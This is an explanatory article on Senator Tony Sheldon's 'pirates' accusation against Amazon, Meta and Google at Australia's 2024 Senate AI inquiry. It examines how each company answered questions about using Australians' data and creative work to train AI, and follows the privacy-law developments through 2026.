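# Tony Sheldon's "pirates" criticism of Amazon, Meta and Google at Australia's Senate AI inquiry

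## What Sheldon said, and the inquiry behind it

Tony Sheldon is a Labor senator in Australia. In 2024 he chaired the Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, a temporary cross-party committee that spent eight months examining what AI would mean for the country. When the committee published its final report on 26 November 2024, Sheldon called Amazon, Meta and Google "pirates" in a statement. He accused the three American companies of taking Australian culture, personal data and creative work to build AI products, giving nothing back, and dodging the committee's questions about it. The dispute centres on training data, which is the text, images, sound and other material from which an AI model learns.

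Muscat (2024) gives the fullest press account of the statement in *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety*, written for the advertising trade publication AdNews. Sheldon said Amazon, Meta and Google "aren't pioneers; they're pirates", "pillaging our culture, data, and creativity" while Australians got nothing. He said the three had committed "arguably the largest act of theft in Australian history" by scraping material (copying it automatically and in bulk) without consent or payment. He also likened their testimony to a cheap magic trick.

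Sheldon had a different complaint about each company. He said Amazon refused to disclose how it uses recordings from its Alexa voice assistant or the works on its Kindle and Audible book services. Google had told the committee that it could not be more open about copyrighted or private data because it had to protect its own intellectual property. Meta, he said, had admitted to scraping the profiles of Australian Facebook and Instagram users back to 2007 but had avoided questions about WhatsApp and Messenger. The committee's own account of the scraping is narrower, covering only posts set to "public".

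"Pirates" therefore covers several complaints that Australian law treats separately. Copyright law applies to copying a novel without a licence, and privacy law applies to reusing somebody's family photographs. Giving a Senate committee a poor answer falls under neither, though it makes the other two harder to investigate.

Sheldon came to the subject from the union movement. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Senator Tony Sheldon*, he was national secretary of the Transport Workers' Union from 2006 to 2019, entered the Senate for New South Wales in 2019, and has been Chief Government Whip there since 9 May 2025. On his website's *About Tony* page, he promises to serve "as a trade unionist first, and a parliamentarian second". That background shows in the statement, where he also argued that an algorithm alone should not hire, roster or manage workers. He made a similar case for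 artists and writers, arguing that a company that profits from people's work should ask them first and pay them. Labor was in government at the time, so he was asking his own party's government for new laws.

Sheldon used the words "pirates" and "pillaging" as the committee's chair, and they are not the committee's own words. Some headlines attributed the accusation more broadly, such as the Indian news site Firstpost's *Australia blasts Amazon, Google, Meta for recklessly stealing data, creativity*. The Australian news agency AAP was more careful, and Dudley-Nicholson's story for it, *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright 'pirates'*, attributed the "pirates" line to Sheldon by name.

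The "pirates" image was Sheldon's, but the committee also accused technology companies of theft. In Recommendation 8 of its final report, the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), it referred to the "unprecedented theft" of creative workers' output by multinational technology companies. In the chapter on regulation, it wrote of "overt and explicit theft of copyrighted information" and the "non-consensual scraping" of personal information. The Copyright Agency, which collects licence fees for Australian authors and publishers, reproduced a passage in which the committee dismissed as "farcical" the companies' argument that using Australian content serves the greater good. A Senate committee is not a court, so its use of the word "theft" does not determine whether any company is legally liable.

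Neither Muscat nor Dudley-Nicholson included a reply from Amazon, Meta or Google, so the companies' side has to come from what they told the committee.

### The committee and its hearings

The Senate set up the committee on 26 March 2024 to report on the "opportunities and impacts for Australia" of AI. The terms of reference, reproduced in the Australian Senate's *Introduction and background*, range from bias and discrimination to elections, the environment and the growth of a local AI industry. They don't mention copyright or training data. Those subjects came up in submissions and senators' questions, under the general heading of risks and harms, and took up a good deal of the committee's time.

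The Australian Senate's *Members* lists six senators on the committee when it reported. Sheldon and Lisa Darmanin were from Labor, and the deputy chair, David Shoebridge, was from the Greens. James McGrath and Linda Reynolds were from the opposition Coalition, and David Pocock was an independent. Labor's two votes could not carry the report alone, and Shoebridge's and Pocock's support gave it a majority. The two Coalition senators dissented from the report's call for a dedicated AI law, one of its 13 recommendations.

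The committee received 245 public submissions and held six public hearings, five in Canberra and one in Sydney, between 20 May and 11 September 2024. Amazon and Google appeared on 16 August and Meta on 11 September. InDaily's *Amazon wants AI-voice audiobooks and copyright law change* (2024), which covered the August session, reported that Amazon and Google wanted Australia to relax its copyright law so that they could train AI on more material. Microsoft also gave evidence on 16 August, but Sheldon did not name it among the "pirates".

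Much of the argument about evasion concerns the two ways a company can give evidence, in speech and in writing. At a hearing, a transcript records the exchange, and a senator who dislikes an answer can ask again. A witness who does not know the answer, or does not want to improvise one, can take the question "on notice" and reply in writing later. According to the Australian Society of Authors, which represents writers, Amazon's head of public policy, Matt Levey, was asked whether the company trained its models on Australian work from its film, book and audio services. He said he was "not familiar with the answer" and agreed to take the question away. Senators can also send new questions in writing after a hearing.

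A company that answers in writing can consult its engineers, so its answer ought to be more exact than one a policy executive gives from memory. But its lawyers also have time to choose the wording, and senators can't point out on the spot that a question has gone unanswered.

The timetable made this worse. The committee's register of replies, the Australian Senate's *Additional Documents*, gives the following dates for Sheldon's own written questions:

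| Company | Questions sent | Answers received |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 9 September 2024 | 20 September 2024 |
| Amazon | 9 September 2024 | 9 October 2024 |
| Meta | 27 September 2024 | 24 October 2024 |

The last public hearing was on 11 September, before any of these answers arrived, so senators could not ask the companies follow-up questions in public. All three sets also arrived after 19 September, the committee's original reporting date. The Senate had moved the deadline to 26 November so that the committee could look at AI's effect on the American presidential election. Without that extension, much of the written evidence behind Sheldon's complaints would have come too late for the report.

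### How developers gather training data

The committee described machine learning as the use of algorithms to derive patterns from training data and apply them to new data. To train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, developers start with a very large body of text and split it into units, each a word or part of a word. The model receives a stretch of this text and calculates how probable each possible next unit is. A training algorithm compares that calculation with the actual next unit and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that unit more probable. Developers repeat this step an enormous number of times. Models that produce pictures or recognise speech also need large numbers of examples, such as captioned images or recordings with transcripts.

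Training produces a very large set of numbers, and nobody can get a full list of sources from the finished model. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training data, which gives outsiders a clue. But a novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her books generally has to ask the developer, as the committee had to.

Developers license some of the material from publishers and picture libraries. They also run crawlers, programs that download and save a web page, then follow its links and do the same on the next page. A company with popular online services can also use what its users have typed, said, photographed or uploaded. It needs no crawler for this because the data are already on its own servers, so Sheldon was speaking loosely when he said that Meta had "scraped" Facebook profiles.

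Privately held data are valuable partly because competitors cannot get them. In *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the second chapter of its final report, the Senate committee argued that "massive stores of privately held data" give Meta, Amazon, Google and other large technology companies an advantage in developing language models. Informal conversation, local slang, regional accents and captioned family photographs are scarcer on the open web than news articles and encyclopaedia entries.

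Amazon's later conduct suggests that it values its own pages highly too. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reported that Amazon had added six more AI-related crawlers to the list it bars from its shopping site. Juozas Kaziukėnas, the independent analyst who spotted the change, thought it had come too late because Amazon's data were already in other companies' training sets.

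### The answers all three companies gave

The committee asked each company how it scraped and curated data for training. Meta, Amazon and Google gave much the same written reply, that they used publicly available information and that website owners who objected could block the copying with a robots.txt file. On their users' data, all three repeatedly referred the committee to their privacy policies and terms of use.

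Material can be "publicly available" and still in copyright, like a newspaper article on an open website. The phrase also does not identify any particular source, so senators learned very little from it about which books or recordings a company had used. The committee complained of a "glaring absence of transparency" and cited as evidence a Stanford University index that rates AI models on 100 indicators of openness. In the May 2024 edition, Google's Gemini scored 47 and Amazon's Titan scored 41. The committee quoted no score for Meta.

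Robots.txt is a short plain-text file that a site owner places at the top level of a website. One line names a crawler, for example "User-agent: GPTBot", which OpenAI uses to collect training data. A line below it, "Disallow: /", tells that crawler to stay out of the entire site. The owner can also block only certain folders, or use an asterisk in place of a name to address every crawler. A compliant crawler fetches this file before anything else and follows it.

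This is an opt-out system, in which copying goes ahead unless somebody objects, and whoever objects has to know which crawlers to name. Amazon lists several on its developer page. Amazon may use what Amazonbot collects to train its AI models. Amzn-SearchBot gathers pages for search and Alexa, and Amazon says it does not crawl for generative AI training. A publisher who wants to appear in Alexa's answers but stay out of the training data has to block Amazonbot and allow Amzn-SearchBot, then make the same kind of choice for every other company's crawlers.

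Compliance is also voluntary. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) describes the protocol as dependent on the good faith of whoever operates the crawler, though it cites earlier research in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the web archive Common Crawl followed the rules. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, however, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) varied the robots.txt rules on websites at Duke University, watched 130 self-identified bots for 40 days, and found that bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules. Some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. These results describe types of bot and do not show that Amazon, Meta or Google ignored anyone's instructions.

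Even if companies always followed robots.txt, most of Sheldon's complaint would remain. Only the person who runs a website can edit its robots.txt file, so an illustrator whose drawings appear on a gallery's site, or a novelist whose book somebody has posted without permission, cannot change it. The file also does not affect copies a crawler made before the owner wrote the rule, or data a company holds on its own platforms. A Facebook user, for example, has no robots.txt file to edit.

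For those users, the companies pointed to their privacy policies. The committee found that the companies used people's data to train AI unless those people opted out, except in Google's Cloud and Workspace services. It observed that users would have to read the policies to learn that they could object, and cited "a recent study" that found an average Australian would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they encountered.

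The committee took that number from an article in the Australian Financial Review. It appears to originate with NordVPN (2023), a company that sells privacy software and so has some interest in the result. NordVPN measured the policies of the 20 most visited websites in Australia and found an average length of 6,876 words, or nearly 29 minutes of reading at 238 words a minute. It multiplied that time by the 96 websites it says a person typically visits in a month, which gives 46.2 hours.

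The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions push the estimate up. Policies on the 20 biggest sites may well be longer than those on the other 76, and people mostly return to sites they already know, so hardly anyone would have to read all 96 policies afresh each month. The Consumer Policy Research Centre's *The cost of managing your privacy* (2024) found a still larger burden in Australia. Its nine participants logged the sites and apps they used over 24 hours in May 2024, and would have needed 14 hours on average to read the policies for that one day. Some of those policies ran to more than 300,000 words, and a few that long can raise an average considerably.

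Both estimates support the committee's general point that hardly anybody reads these documents, but they are less informative about the three companies in particular. At NordVPN's average length, reading one policy from each company would take just under an hour and a half. Meta's might take longer, because Facebook's and Instagram's policies were the longest in almost every country NordVPN looked at. The committee's senators and staff had time to read Amazon's terms of use and privacy policy, but the committee found no answer there to most of its questions about Alexa.

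## Meta: public Facebook and Instagram posts since 2007

Meta gave evidence in Canberra on 11 September 2024, at the committee's last public hearing. Melinda Claybaugh, its director of global privacy policy, took most of the questions about training data. Simon Milner, its vice-president of public policy for the Asia-Pacific, appeared with her.

Claybaugh first answered in general terms, saying Meta used "publicly, widely accessible data that is available online" (South Western Times, *Meta executives confirm tech giant scraping public data since 2007*), which could describe data from almost any website. Sheldon asked whether Meta had used Australians' posts from as far back as 2007 to feed its AI products. Claybaugh replied, "we have not done that", according to *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts*, Evans's (2024) report for the public broadcaster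 ABC.

Shoebridge, the deputy chair, immediately challenged Claybaugh. He asked whether Meta had in reality decided to scrape the photos and text from "every public post on Instagram or Facebook since 2007", unless users had consciously set them to private. Claybaugh replied, "Correct."

She tried to continue, but Sheldon interrupted to complain about the length of Meta's privacy policy, according to The Canberra Times' *Meta Utilizes Public Facebook and Instagram Posts to Train AI* (2024). The inquiry's best-known admission is therefore a single word of agreement with a senator's description. It isn't clear why she had denied it a moment earlier. She may have taken Sheldon's question, which Evans paraphrases rather than quotes, to include private posts. Meta later confirmed in written answers of 24 October, cited in the Australian Senate's final report, that it had trained on Facebook and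 Instagram content published since 2007 if the privacy setting was "public".

The oldest posts date from 2007, but Meta began training AI on them later. Some reports confused the two dates. Muscat (2024), in *Meta admits to collecting Australians’ data*, wrote that Meta had been feeding posts into its AI models "since 2007", and the South Western Times story gave the same impression. The difference mattered to Sheldon's complaint, because he objected that people had posted family photos long before the technology existed.

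### What Meta had already disclosed

ACS's *Meta grilled over Australian posts used to train AI*, from the news service of the Australian Computer Society, notes that Meta publicly disclosed the practice in 2023, when it said it was using "publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook" to help train its generative AI. Those posts included Australian ones. Some reporters, including Swan (2024) in The Age article *Meta Admits Australians Cannot Opt Out of 'Predatory' AI Data Scraping*, dated the practice from a June 2024 change to Meta's privacy policy. By ACS's account, that date is at least several months too late.

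Meta had been much vaguer about the age of the material. The New York Times asked in June 2024 when the collection had started and how far back it went, and Meta did not answer, according to *Meta fed its AI on almost everything you’ve posted publicly since 2007* (2024). The main new fact from the hearing was that the material went back to 2007. A careful reader of the 2023 disclosure would have known that public photos might be used for training, but not how far back Meta had gone. The hearing also confirmed that Australians could not refuse, and that the data included children's photos if an adult had posted them.

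### Why Europeans could object and Australians could not

Sheldon asked Claybaugh whether Meta would give Australians the choice it gave Europeans. She replied that Meta had designed the European option for "a very specific legal framework" and that she could not speak for the future. According to Swan, she said "It is not" when asked whether it was happening now.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for each use of personal data. One ground is consent, which the company must get beforehand. Another is "legitimate interests", which lets a company use the data without asking if its interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned, but gives those people a right to object. Meta relied on legitimate interests for AI training, so it had to provide a way to object.

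Claybaugh told the senators there was "an ongoing legal question" in Europe over how existing privacy law applied to AI training, and that Meta had paused the launch of its AI products there until it had more certainty. "The solution in Europe is specific to Europe," she said, as quoted by Dudley-Nicholson in *Privacy law calls as Meta admits farming Aussie photos*. Shoebridge then asked what Meta would do if Australian lawmakers adopted Europe's privacy controls, and she said it would comply.

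Fortune's *Meta admits in Australia hearing that it trains AI on user data* (2024) took this to mean that Meta would hold back only where governments forced it to. Events in Britain that week support this reading. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had asked Meta in June to pause its plans to train on British users' posts, and Meta did. On 13 September, two days after the Canberra hearing, ICO (2024) announced that Meta would resume, after making it simpler for users to object and giving them more time to do so. Australia's equivalent regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), told ACS in June that it had asked Meta for a meeting.

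Australians' one remaining choice was to stop posting publicly, as Claybaugh pointed out at the hearing. Meta had told The New York Times that any setting other than "public" would keep posts out of later collection. But hiding a photo on Facebook does not reverse the changes that training has already made to the model's internal numbers. TechRadar's *Australian Facebook and Instagram posts are feeding Meta's AI machine* made this point about someone who hides a post from 2010 after hearing the news.

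Users also give up more by making their posts private than they would by opting out. A wedding photographer or café owner, for example, uses Instagram to reach strangers. An opt-out would let them stay visible to customers while keeping their pictures out of training, but Meta's Australian settings made them choose between the two. Only the person who posted a picture can change its privacy setting, so someone who appears in a friend's public album cannot make it private.

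### Consent, and photographs of children

Senators asked Claybaugh whether anybody could have agreed in 2007 to a use that nobody had yet invented. Claybaugh replied, "I can't speak to what people did or did not know." Sheldon later asked in writing how such consent could be possible, and the final report records that Meta did not answer.

In a statement after the hearing, Sheldon said "Meta must think we're mugs" if it expected anyone to believe that a person uploading a family photo in 2007 had consented to its use in AI training. He called the practice "predatory". He also said that if privacy law allowed it, the law had to change, so in September he left open the possibility that Meta had done nothing illegal. He did not add that qualification in November, when he spoke of an "act of theft".

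Meta's position depends on treating the word "public", together with its terms and privacy policy, as sufficient permission. The policy is weak support for that position. Dudley-Nicholson and Brookes, in *Meta admits scraping Australian users’ posts to train AI*, both put its length at 20,000 words, which would take about 84 minutes to read at the speed NordVPN assumed. Brookes reports that Meta's own witnesses accepted that users weren't reading it. Even a user who read the whole policy in 2007 would have learned nothing about language models.

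Shoebridge gave the example of a mother who posts about her daughter's birth in 2010 and fifth birthday in 2015, and who could never have imagined Meta feeding the girl's name and face into an AI model. He asked Claybaugh whether she could see the ethical problem. She answered that Meta filtered personal information out of the data and had a layered approach to privacy, meant to stop a model memorising and repeating someone's personal data. According to ACS, she called the suggestion of an ethical problem "a subjective determination". Filtering addresses the worry that a stranger might get the girl's name out of a chatbot, but even a perfect filter would not answer Shoebridge's question of whether Meta should have used the birthday post at all.

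The final report and the newspapers appear to contradict each other about photographs of children. Meta told the committee that it did not train on data from the accounts of people under 18. The committee wrote that Meta "did not answer questions" about whether this protection extended to pictures of children on adults' accounts. But Evans reports that when Sheldon asked about the public photos of his own children on his account, Claybaugh acknowledged that Meta would scrape them. Brookes also reports this concession, and Dudley-Nicholson quotes Claybaugh as saying, "We are using public photos posted by people over 18."

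A footnote in the final report explains the difference: the committee was describing Meta's written answers of 24 October, not the hearing. Claybaugh had conceded the point at the hearing in September, but according to the committee, Meta did not answer when Sheldon asked again in writing. The committee's criticism of the written reply can stand, but its passage on the subject omits her spoken answer, which makes the matter look less settled than it was. Meta used public photographs of children if they were posted from an adult's account.

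Claybaugh could not say what happened to posts that adult users had made as minors, and Meta did not clarify this in writing either. This could affect many people. Someone who was 15 in 2007 was about 32 by the time of the hearing. If Meta looks only at an account holder's present age, it treats everything that person posted publicly while at school as an adult's post.

The final report also lists WhatsApp and Messenger, Meta's private messaging services, among the subjects on which Meta gave no answer. This is odd, because Meta could easily have repeated its earlier public statement, quoted by TechRadar, that it did not train on "private posts" or on "the content of your private messages with friends and family". That statement doesn't obviously cover a message to a business or a conversation with Meta's own AI assistant, however. Sheldon was right that Meta had avoided the question, but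 the committee did not find that Meta had trained on private chats.

According to the committee's register, Meta replied within six days to written questions that David Pocock, the independent senator, sent on 12 September. Sheldon sent a more detailed list and waited nearly four weeks for a reply. On children's photos, at least, the reply gave him less information than Claybaugh already had.

### Meta's case, and Australian privacy law

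Meta defended the practice by arguing that the posts were public and that no Australian law required an opt-out. Its spokeswoman told The Age that it had disclosed the practice, and the company said it was following the same approach as Google and OpenAI. It also argued that Australians benefited, because a model trained on too narrow a range of people will serve everyone else badly. InDaily Queensland's *Facebook, Instagram admit they’ve been stealing Aussie content to ‘train AI tools’* (2024) reported that a Meta representative told senators it was "incredibly helpful to have a lot of data from Australians".

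The argument about bias has some merit, because a system trained on few examples of Australian speech or life will probably handle both poorly. But the argument supports collecting posts from many Australians, not from every adult who did not hide them. To justify refusing an opt-out, Meta would have to show that the people opting out would be so numerous, or so different from other users, that the remaining data would be unrepresentative. The press accounts of the hearing contain no such evidence.

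According to The Canberra Times, when the Labor senator Varun Ghosh asked Milner whether Meta should get people's agreement first, Milner replied that most internet users would find it "extremely annoying" to have to opt in every time. That concern is understandable, but Sheldon had asked for the European opt-out, and an objection form wouldn't interrupt people who didn't look for it.

Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University in Melbourne, questioned how far the posts being public justified Meta's use of them. She told Brookes that social media companies were relying on a precedent from search engines, which copy web pages without asking. Website owners accepted that because search brought them visitors. Australians whose posts were used to train Meta's models did not know, she said, and it wasn't clear that they had gained anything. She also suggested that Meta might have breached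 European law if the Australian posts included photos of Europeans.

Meta's claim that no Australian law required an opt-out was better supported. Australia's Privacy Act, unlike European law, gives people no general right to object to the use of their personal information. But the training could still breach the Act's sixth Australian Privacy Principle, which restricts what a company may do with personal information it already holds. A company that collected information for one purpose generally needs consent to use it for another, unless the person would reasonably expect the new use and it is related to the original purpose.

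In October 2024, after the hearing but before Meta sent Sheldon its written answers, the OAIC published guidance on how these rules apply to training generative AI. It warned developers not to assume they could train on data simply because it was publicly available. It also said a company reusing information it already held would often find it hard to show that people had reasonably expected their information to be used for AI training. It advised companies in doubt to seek consent or offer a meaningful opt-out.

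Under that guidance, Meta's case looks weak for the oldest posts. It is hard to see how someone sharing pictures with friends in 2007 could have expected a use that a witness acknowledged only when pressed by senators seventeen years later. Meta's case is stronger for posts made after its 2023 disclosure, at least for users who saw it. The guidance is the regulator's view of the law, not a ruling, so it does not establish that Meta broke the Privacy Act. But the argument that no law requires an opt-out is incomplete, because offering one could have reduced Meta's risk under existing Australian law.

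### Developments to late 2026

European law delayed Meta's training but did not prevent it. Meta began training on the public posts of adults in the EU in May 2025, after a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop it. Users there could object through a form, but Meta used the public posts of those who did not, much as it did in Australia.

Meta continued to include users by default. In July 2026 it launched an AI image tool that could draw on public Instagram profiles, and automatically opted in everyone who had one, according to Scripps News' *Meta AI image tool can use public Instagram posts* (2026). Five days after that report, Davison's *Muse highlights privacy, copyright issues in AI training* (2026) reported that Meta had withdrawn the Muse feature.

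New terms followed in the autumn. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, reported in late October that people in Britain and the EU could object to certain uses of their information, "for now". The Ukrainian outlet Texty, in *Персональні дані для штучного інтелекту Meta* ("Personal data for Meta's artificial intelligence"), added that Meta was widening its rights over content from business accounts, including material on linked websites, so a café owner's website might be affected as well as her Instagram page. Two years after Sheldon asked for "the EU option", where people lived still affected whether they could object.

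A review of the Privacy Act that began in 2020 found the law outdated, and in September 2023 the government agreed in principle to a right to object, which would require a company to answer an objection in writing and give reasons. That is weaker than a right to refuse, but it would have given Australians a formal way to challenge Meta. The government introduced its first reform bill on 12 September 2024, the day after Claybaugh's evidence, but left the right to object for a later round of reform. Parliament passed the bill that November. The new Act allows people to sue over serious invasions of privacy and gave the OAIC until 10 December 2026 to put a children's online privacy code in place.

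## Amazon and Google: what they would not say about their own services

No Amazon or Google witness made an admission as plain as Claybaugh's. But the two companies gave the senators some information about Alexa and Google's business software at the August hearing, and Sheldon's November statement left out part of it.

### Alexa recordings and licensed news

Varun Ghosh asked Matt Levey, Amazon's head of public policy, whether the company captured audio from Alexa devices in Australian homes. Levey said a device records nothing until it detects its wake word, normally "Alexa". Software then turns the request into text and works out a reply. Pash (2024), in *Alexa*, quotes him as saying that Amazon used "some limited number of voice recordings at a global level" to improve the service. He said customers could opt out of this and delete their data at any time.

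Levey did not know whether Amazon's sample included Australians. He could not say how much voice data the company collected, according to *Amazon's AI Development Under Scrutiny for Transparency and Privacy Issues*, a news.com.au report of the hearing.

"Improve the service" could mean anything from fixing faults to training a model. The committee took Levey as confirming that Amazon trained its AI on the recordings, and Amazon's earlier statements support that reading. In 2019, International Business Times quoted an Amazon vice-president on the benefits of "training Alexa with voice recordings and transcripts" from a wide range of customers. The same year, Amazon told US Senator Chris Coons that it kept recordings and transcripts until customers chose to delete them.

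Sheldon said in November that Amazon had refused to disclose how it uses Alexa recordings. This was an overstatement, because Levey had disclosed one use and described an opt-out. Amazon did refuse to give details, mostly referring Sheldon to its terms of use and privacy policy. The final report contains no figure for the recordings, and nothing on whether Amazon used them to train any model besides Alexa's own.

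Amazon has since withdrawn one privacy setting. Until 28 March 2025, owners of three Echo models in the United States could have the device turn their speech into text itself, so that no audio left the house. Amazon removed the option as it introduced a generative AI version of Alexa, which it said needed the processing power of its data centres. Customers could still tell Amazon not to save their recordings. Amazon had never offered the option in Australia, but its removal shows that the company can withdraw the "control" Levey described.

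Amazon has deals with the ABC, news.com.au and other publishers so that Alexa can answer questions about current events. Ghosh also asked whether those contracts expressly covered use in AI models or were just a general purchase of content. Levey said he was not familiar with the details. "Oh, come on Mr Levey," Sheldon said. Levey then said he understood that the licence applied only to Alexa and not to other Amazon services. Pash reports that Levey could not say whether the contract allowed additional uses and did not want to speculate.

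A voice assistant can look up a licensed article and read from it without changing the underlying model, but training on the article changes the model, and the effect remains after the licence runs out. Publishers would therefore normally want to price the two uses separately. Levey's answer did not make clear which one Amazon had bought.

### Kindle, Audible and Prime Video

Amazon was much less forthcoming about the books, recordings and films on its own platforms. According to the Australian Society of Authors, when Levey said he did not know whether Amazon had trained on them, Sheldon replied that this "defies belief" and that he "would be terrified" if he were a writer or voice actor.

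Amazon replied to Ghosh in writing on 6 September, according to the Australian Senate's register. In its October reply to Sheldon's own questions, it wrote, "we don't disclose specific sources of our training data", and added that, as a rightsholder itself, it took concerns about intellectual property seriously. Its witness had not known the answer in August, but the October reply was a flat refusal, as Sheldon described it.

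A refusal to answer isn't an admission, however. If a company says "no" whenever it can, its first silence will reveal that the answer is "yes", so it may prefer never to answer. The committee presented Amazon's reply alongside a former executive's allegation that the company had told its language-model teams to ignore copyright law. As the committee reported it, that allegation does not mention Kindle or Audible.

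Amazon was testing AI-generated narrators for audiobooks, InDaily reported, and voice actors had told an earlier hearing that Audible's contracts gave Amazon perpetual rights to make facsimiles of their voices without credit or payment. Levey replied that Audible did not permit anyone to depict a person's voice or likeness without consent. But a narrator who has signed such a contract may already have consented, and according to AdNews' *Australian creatives should be 'terrified'*, Levey also said that Audible had no plans to change its current contracts. His assurance about consent covered only imitation, not the use of thousands of hours of narration to train a synthetic voice that resembles nobody in particular.

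In August 2026, the technology site 404 Media reported that it had hidden a tracking device in a rare book it suspected an AI company would buy, and had followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas. Employees there cut the bindings off printed books and scan the pages, destroying the books, according to 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*. Amazon said it bought books through commercial channels to improve its products and services. City AM's *Amazon says it buys books in bulk to ‘improve products’* noted that the company did not explicitly confirm it was using the scans to train its AI. eWeek's *Amazon Is Reportedly Buying and Destroying Books to Feed Its AI* pointed out that nobody had accused Amazon of taking the tracked books from pirate libraries.

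Many old and out-of-print books have no digital edition, so Amazon would have reason to scan paper copies whatever it did with its Kindle files. Its willingness to buy and destroy paper copies therefore doesn't show that it leaves those files alone.

### Google's answer on 28 products

Google sent Tulsee Doshi, its product director for responsible AI. Her one clear commitment to the senators was that Google does not train models on data from Google Cloud or Workspace customers unless they have opted in or given written permission. Google Cloud rents out computing power, and Workspace is office software that includes the business version of Gmail.

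She was less direct when asked about user data from Gmail and Google Books, saying, "Our models are trained on publicly available information from the web." Sheldon then sent Google a written list of 28 of its products and services and asked which had supplied user data for training AI. Google replied that it trained only on publicly available data and referred him to its privacy policy. The policy's clause on training, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors such documents, only repeats that Google uses "publicly available information to help train Google's AI models".

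Taken literally, Google's reply was more informative than Amazon's, because it indirectly denied training on Gmail, while Amazon refused to answer. Private emails aren't publicly available, so if Google trained only on public data, as it said, it didn't train on them. The same applies to most of the text of in-copyright books in Google Books, which usually shows readers only short extracts. The committee could fairly call the responses "less clear", since Doshi could have just said no.

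"Only" doesn't describe Google's later practice. The model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a technical summary published with the model in November 2025, lists data collected from users of Google's products and services among the training sources, subject to Google's terms and users' settings. Google may also use conversations with the Gemini chatbot to train its models, and ConductAtlas notes that the setting that allows this is on by default for most users. Even before the committee reported, Axios' *What Google's AI knows about you* (2024) found that Google could use prompts from Workspace Labs, a programme for trying out experimental features, to improve its services.

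Google's answer in September 2024 could still have been true, because the model card describes a later model and improving a service need not involve training one. But the evidence shows why Sheldon asked about each product separately, since a general statement about public data can be broadly right and still leave out the chatbot.

Google eventually gave the plain answer about Gmail that Doshi had not. In November 2025, after posts spread online claiming that Google had started training Gemini on people's email, a spokesperson told the technology site The Verge that the company does not use Gmail content to train Gemini. However, if personal account holders choose to share Workspace data with the Gemini app, or with Search for its Personal Intelligence feature, Google may use that data for training, according to its *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides,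 Meet*. For Workspace content generally, Google still promises not to train generative models on it outside the customer's own organisation without permission.

### YouTube and the meaning of "publicly available"

Anyone can watch a public YouTube video, so it is publicly available in the ordinary sense, even though somebody usually owns the copyright and Google already has the file on its own servers. Google's reply could therefore cover YouTube videos without naming YouTube. The phrase "publicly available" would exclude a family video marked private, but a musician could not learn from it whether Google had used her songs, how many, or whether it thought it had her permission.

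The committee asked whether Google trained its models on the copyrighted material it publishes on YouTube and YouTube Music. Google declined to respond, according to *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, the fourth chapter of the committee's final report.

Google was more open outside the inquiry. In September 2024, the month it sent Sheldon its written answers, YouTube published a blog post about using creators' videos for AI, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’*. On 18 November, eight days before the final report, Axios quoted Google as saying it used uploads for "machine learning and AI applications", including new generative features such as automatic dubbing.

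Dubbing YouTube videos is a narrower purpose than training a general-purpose model, but by June 2025 Google had confirmed that it also used YouTube videos to train Gemini and its video generator, Veo 3. Google said it used only some public videos, but Techweez (2025) reported that the company did not say how many or which ones. Creators could not opt out.

Google's claim to have permission rests on YouTube's terms of service, which uploaders accept. Mark Lezama, a partner at the American law firm Knobbe Martens, told Dataconomy (2025) that creators may have grounds to argue that those terms do not license AI training. The claim is weaker still when uploaders don't own everything in their videos. Someone who posts a wedding video with a hit song in the background cannot license the song to Google. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google imposes unfair terms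 on publishers and YouTube creators, or uses their work for AI without appropriate compensation, according to The Guardian's *EU Opens Investigation into Google's Use of Online Content for AI Models* (2025).

The phrase is also useful to Google in policy debates. Google's paper *Generative AI and Privacy* (2024), published two months before the hearing, recommended that policymakers "protect access to publicly available data". That request is modest if it covers only data such as government statistics, but less so if it also covers every album on YouTube.

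### Trade secrets and the charge of hypocrisy

At the hearing, Doshi was asked why Google would not be transparent about its training data. She spoke of "balancing the needs and privacy of our users" and of "protecting IP and information that contributes to industry competitiveness". The committee called this hypocrisy, arguing that Google was citing its own intellectual property as a reason not to disclose what it had done with other people's.

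Google has a partial defence, because copyright and trade secrecy protect different things. Copyright restricts who may copy a published book, while a trade secret is valuable only as long as competitors don't know it. A company can therefore want to keep its methods secret and argue, without contradiction, that it may lawfully train on published books. But the committee could fairly object that Google's secrecy also shields it from novelists, who cannot enforce their copyright unless they know who copied their books.

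User privacy is a poor reason for refusing to name products, since Google could say whether it trains on Gmail without exposing anyone's messages. Competition is a better reason. PYMNTS, citing an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, reports that AI companies regard the selection, composition and treatment of training data as core intellectual capital, and fear that rivals could infer their methods from detailed disclosures. A developer may spend heavily to learn what mix of computer code and conversation to use, or which low-quality pages to discard, and publishing the full recipe would let rivals use those findings for free.

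A yes or no for each of the 28 products on Sheldon's list would not reveal how the companies mix or filter their training data. Competitors could do little with the answers, because they have no access to Gmail's messages or Alexa's recordings. YouTube is a partial exception, since confirming that its videos make good training data might encourage others to copy them. Google had already given a product-level answer for Cloud and Workspace, whose business customers might well have gone elsewhere without one. Meta had named Facebook and Instagram but said nothing about its private messaging services.

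Fear of lawsuits may explain the silence better than competition does. If Amazon confirmed that it had trained on Kindle books, it would give authors' lawyers their first piece of evidence. That commercial worry is understandable, but it doesn't make the information a trade secret.

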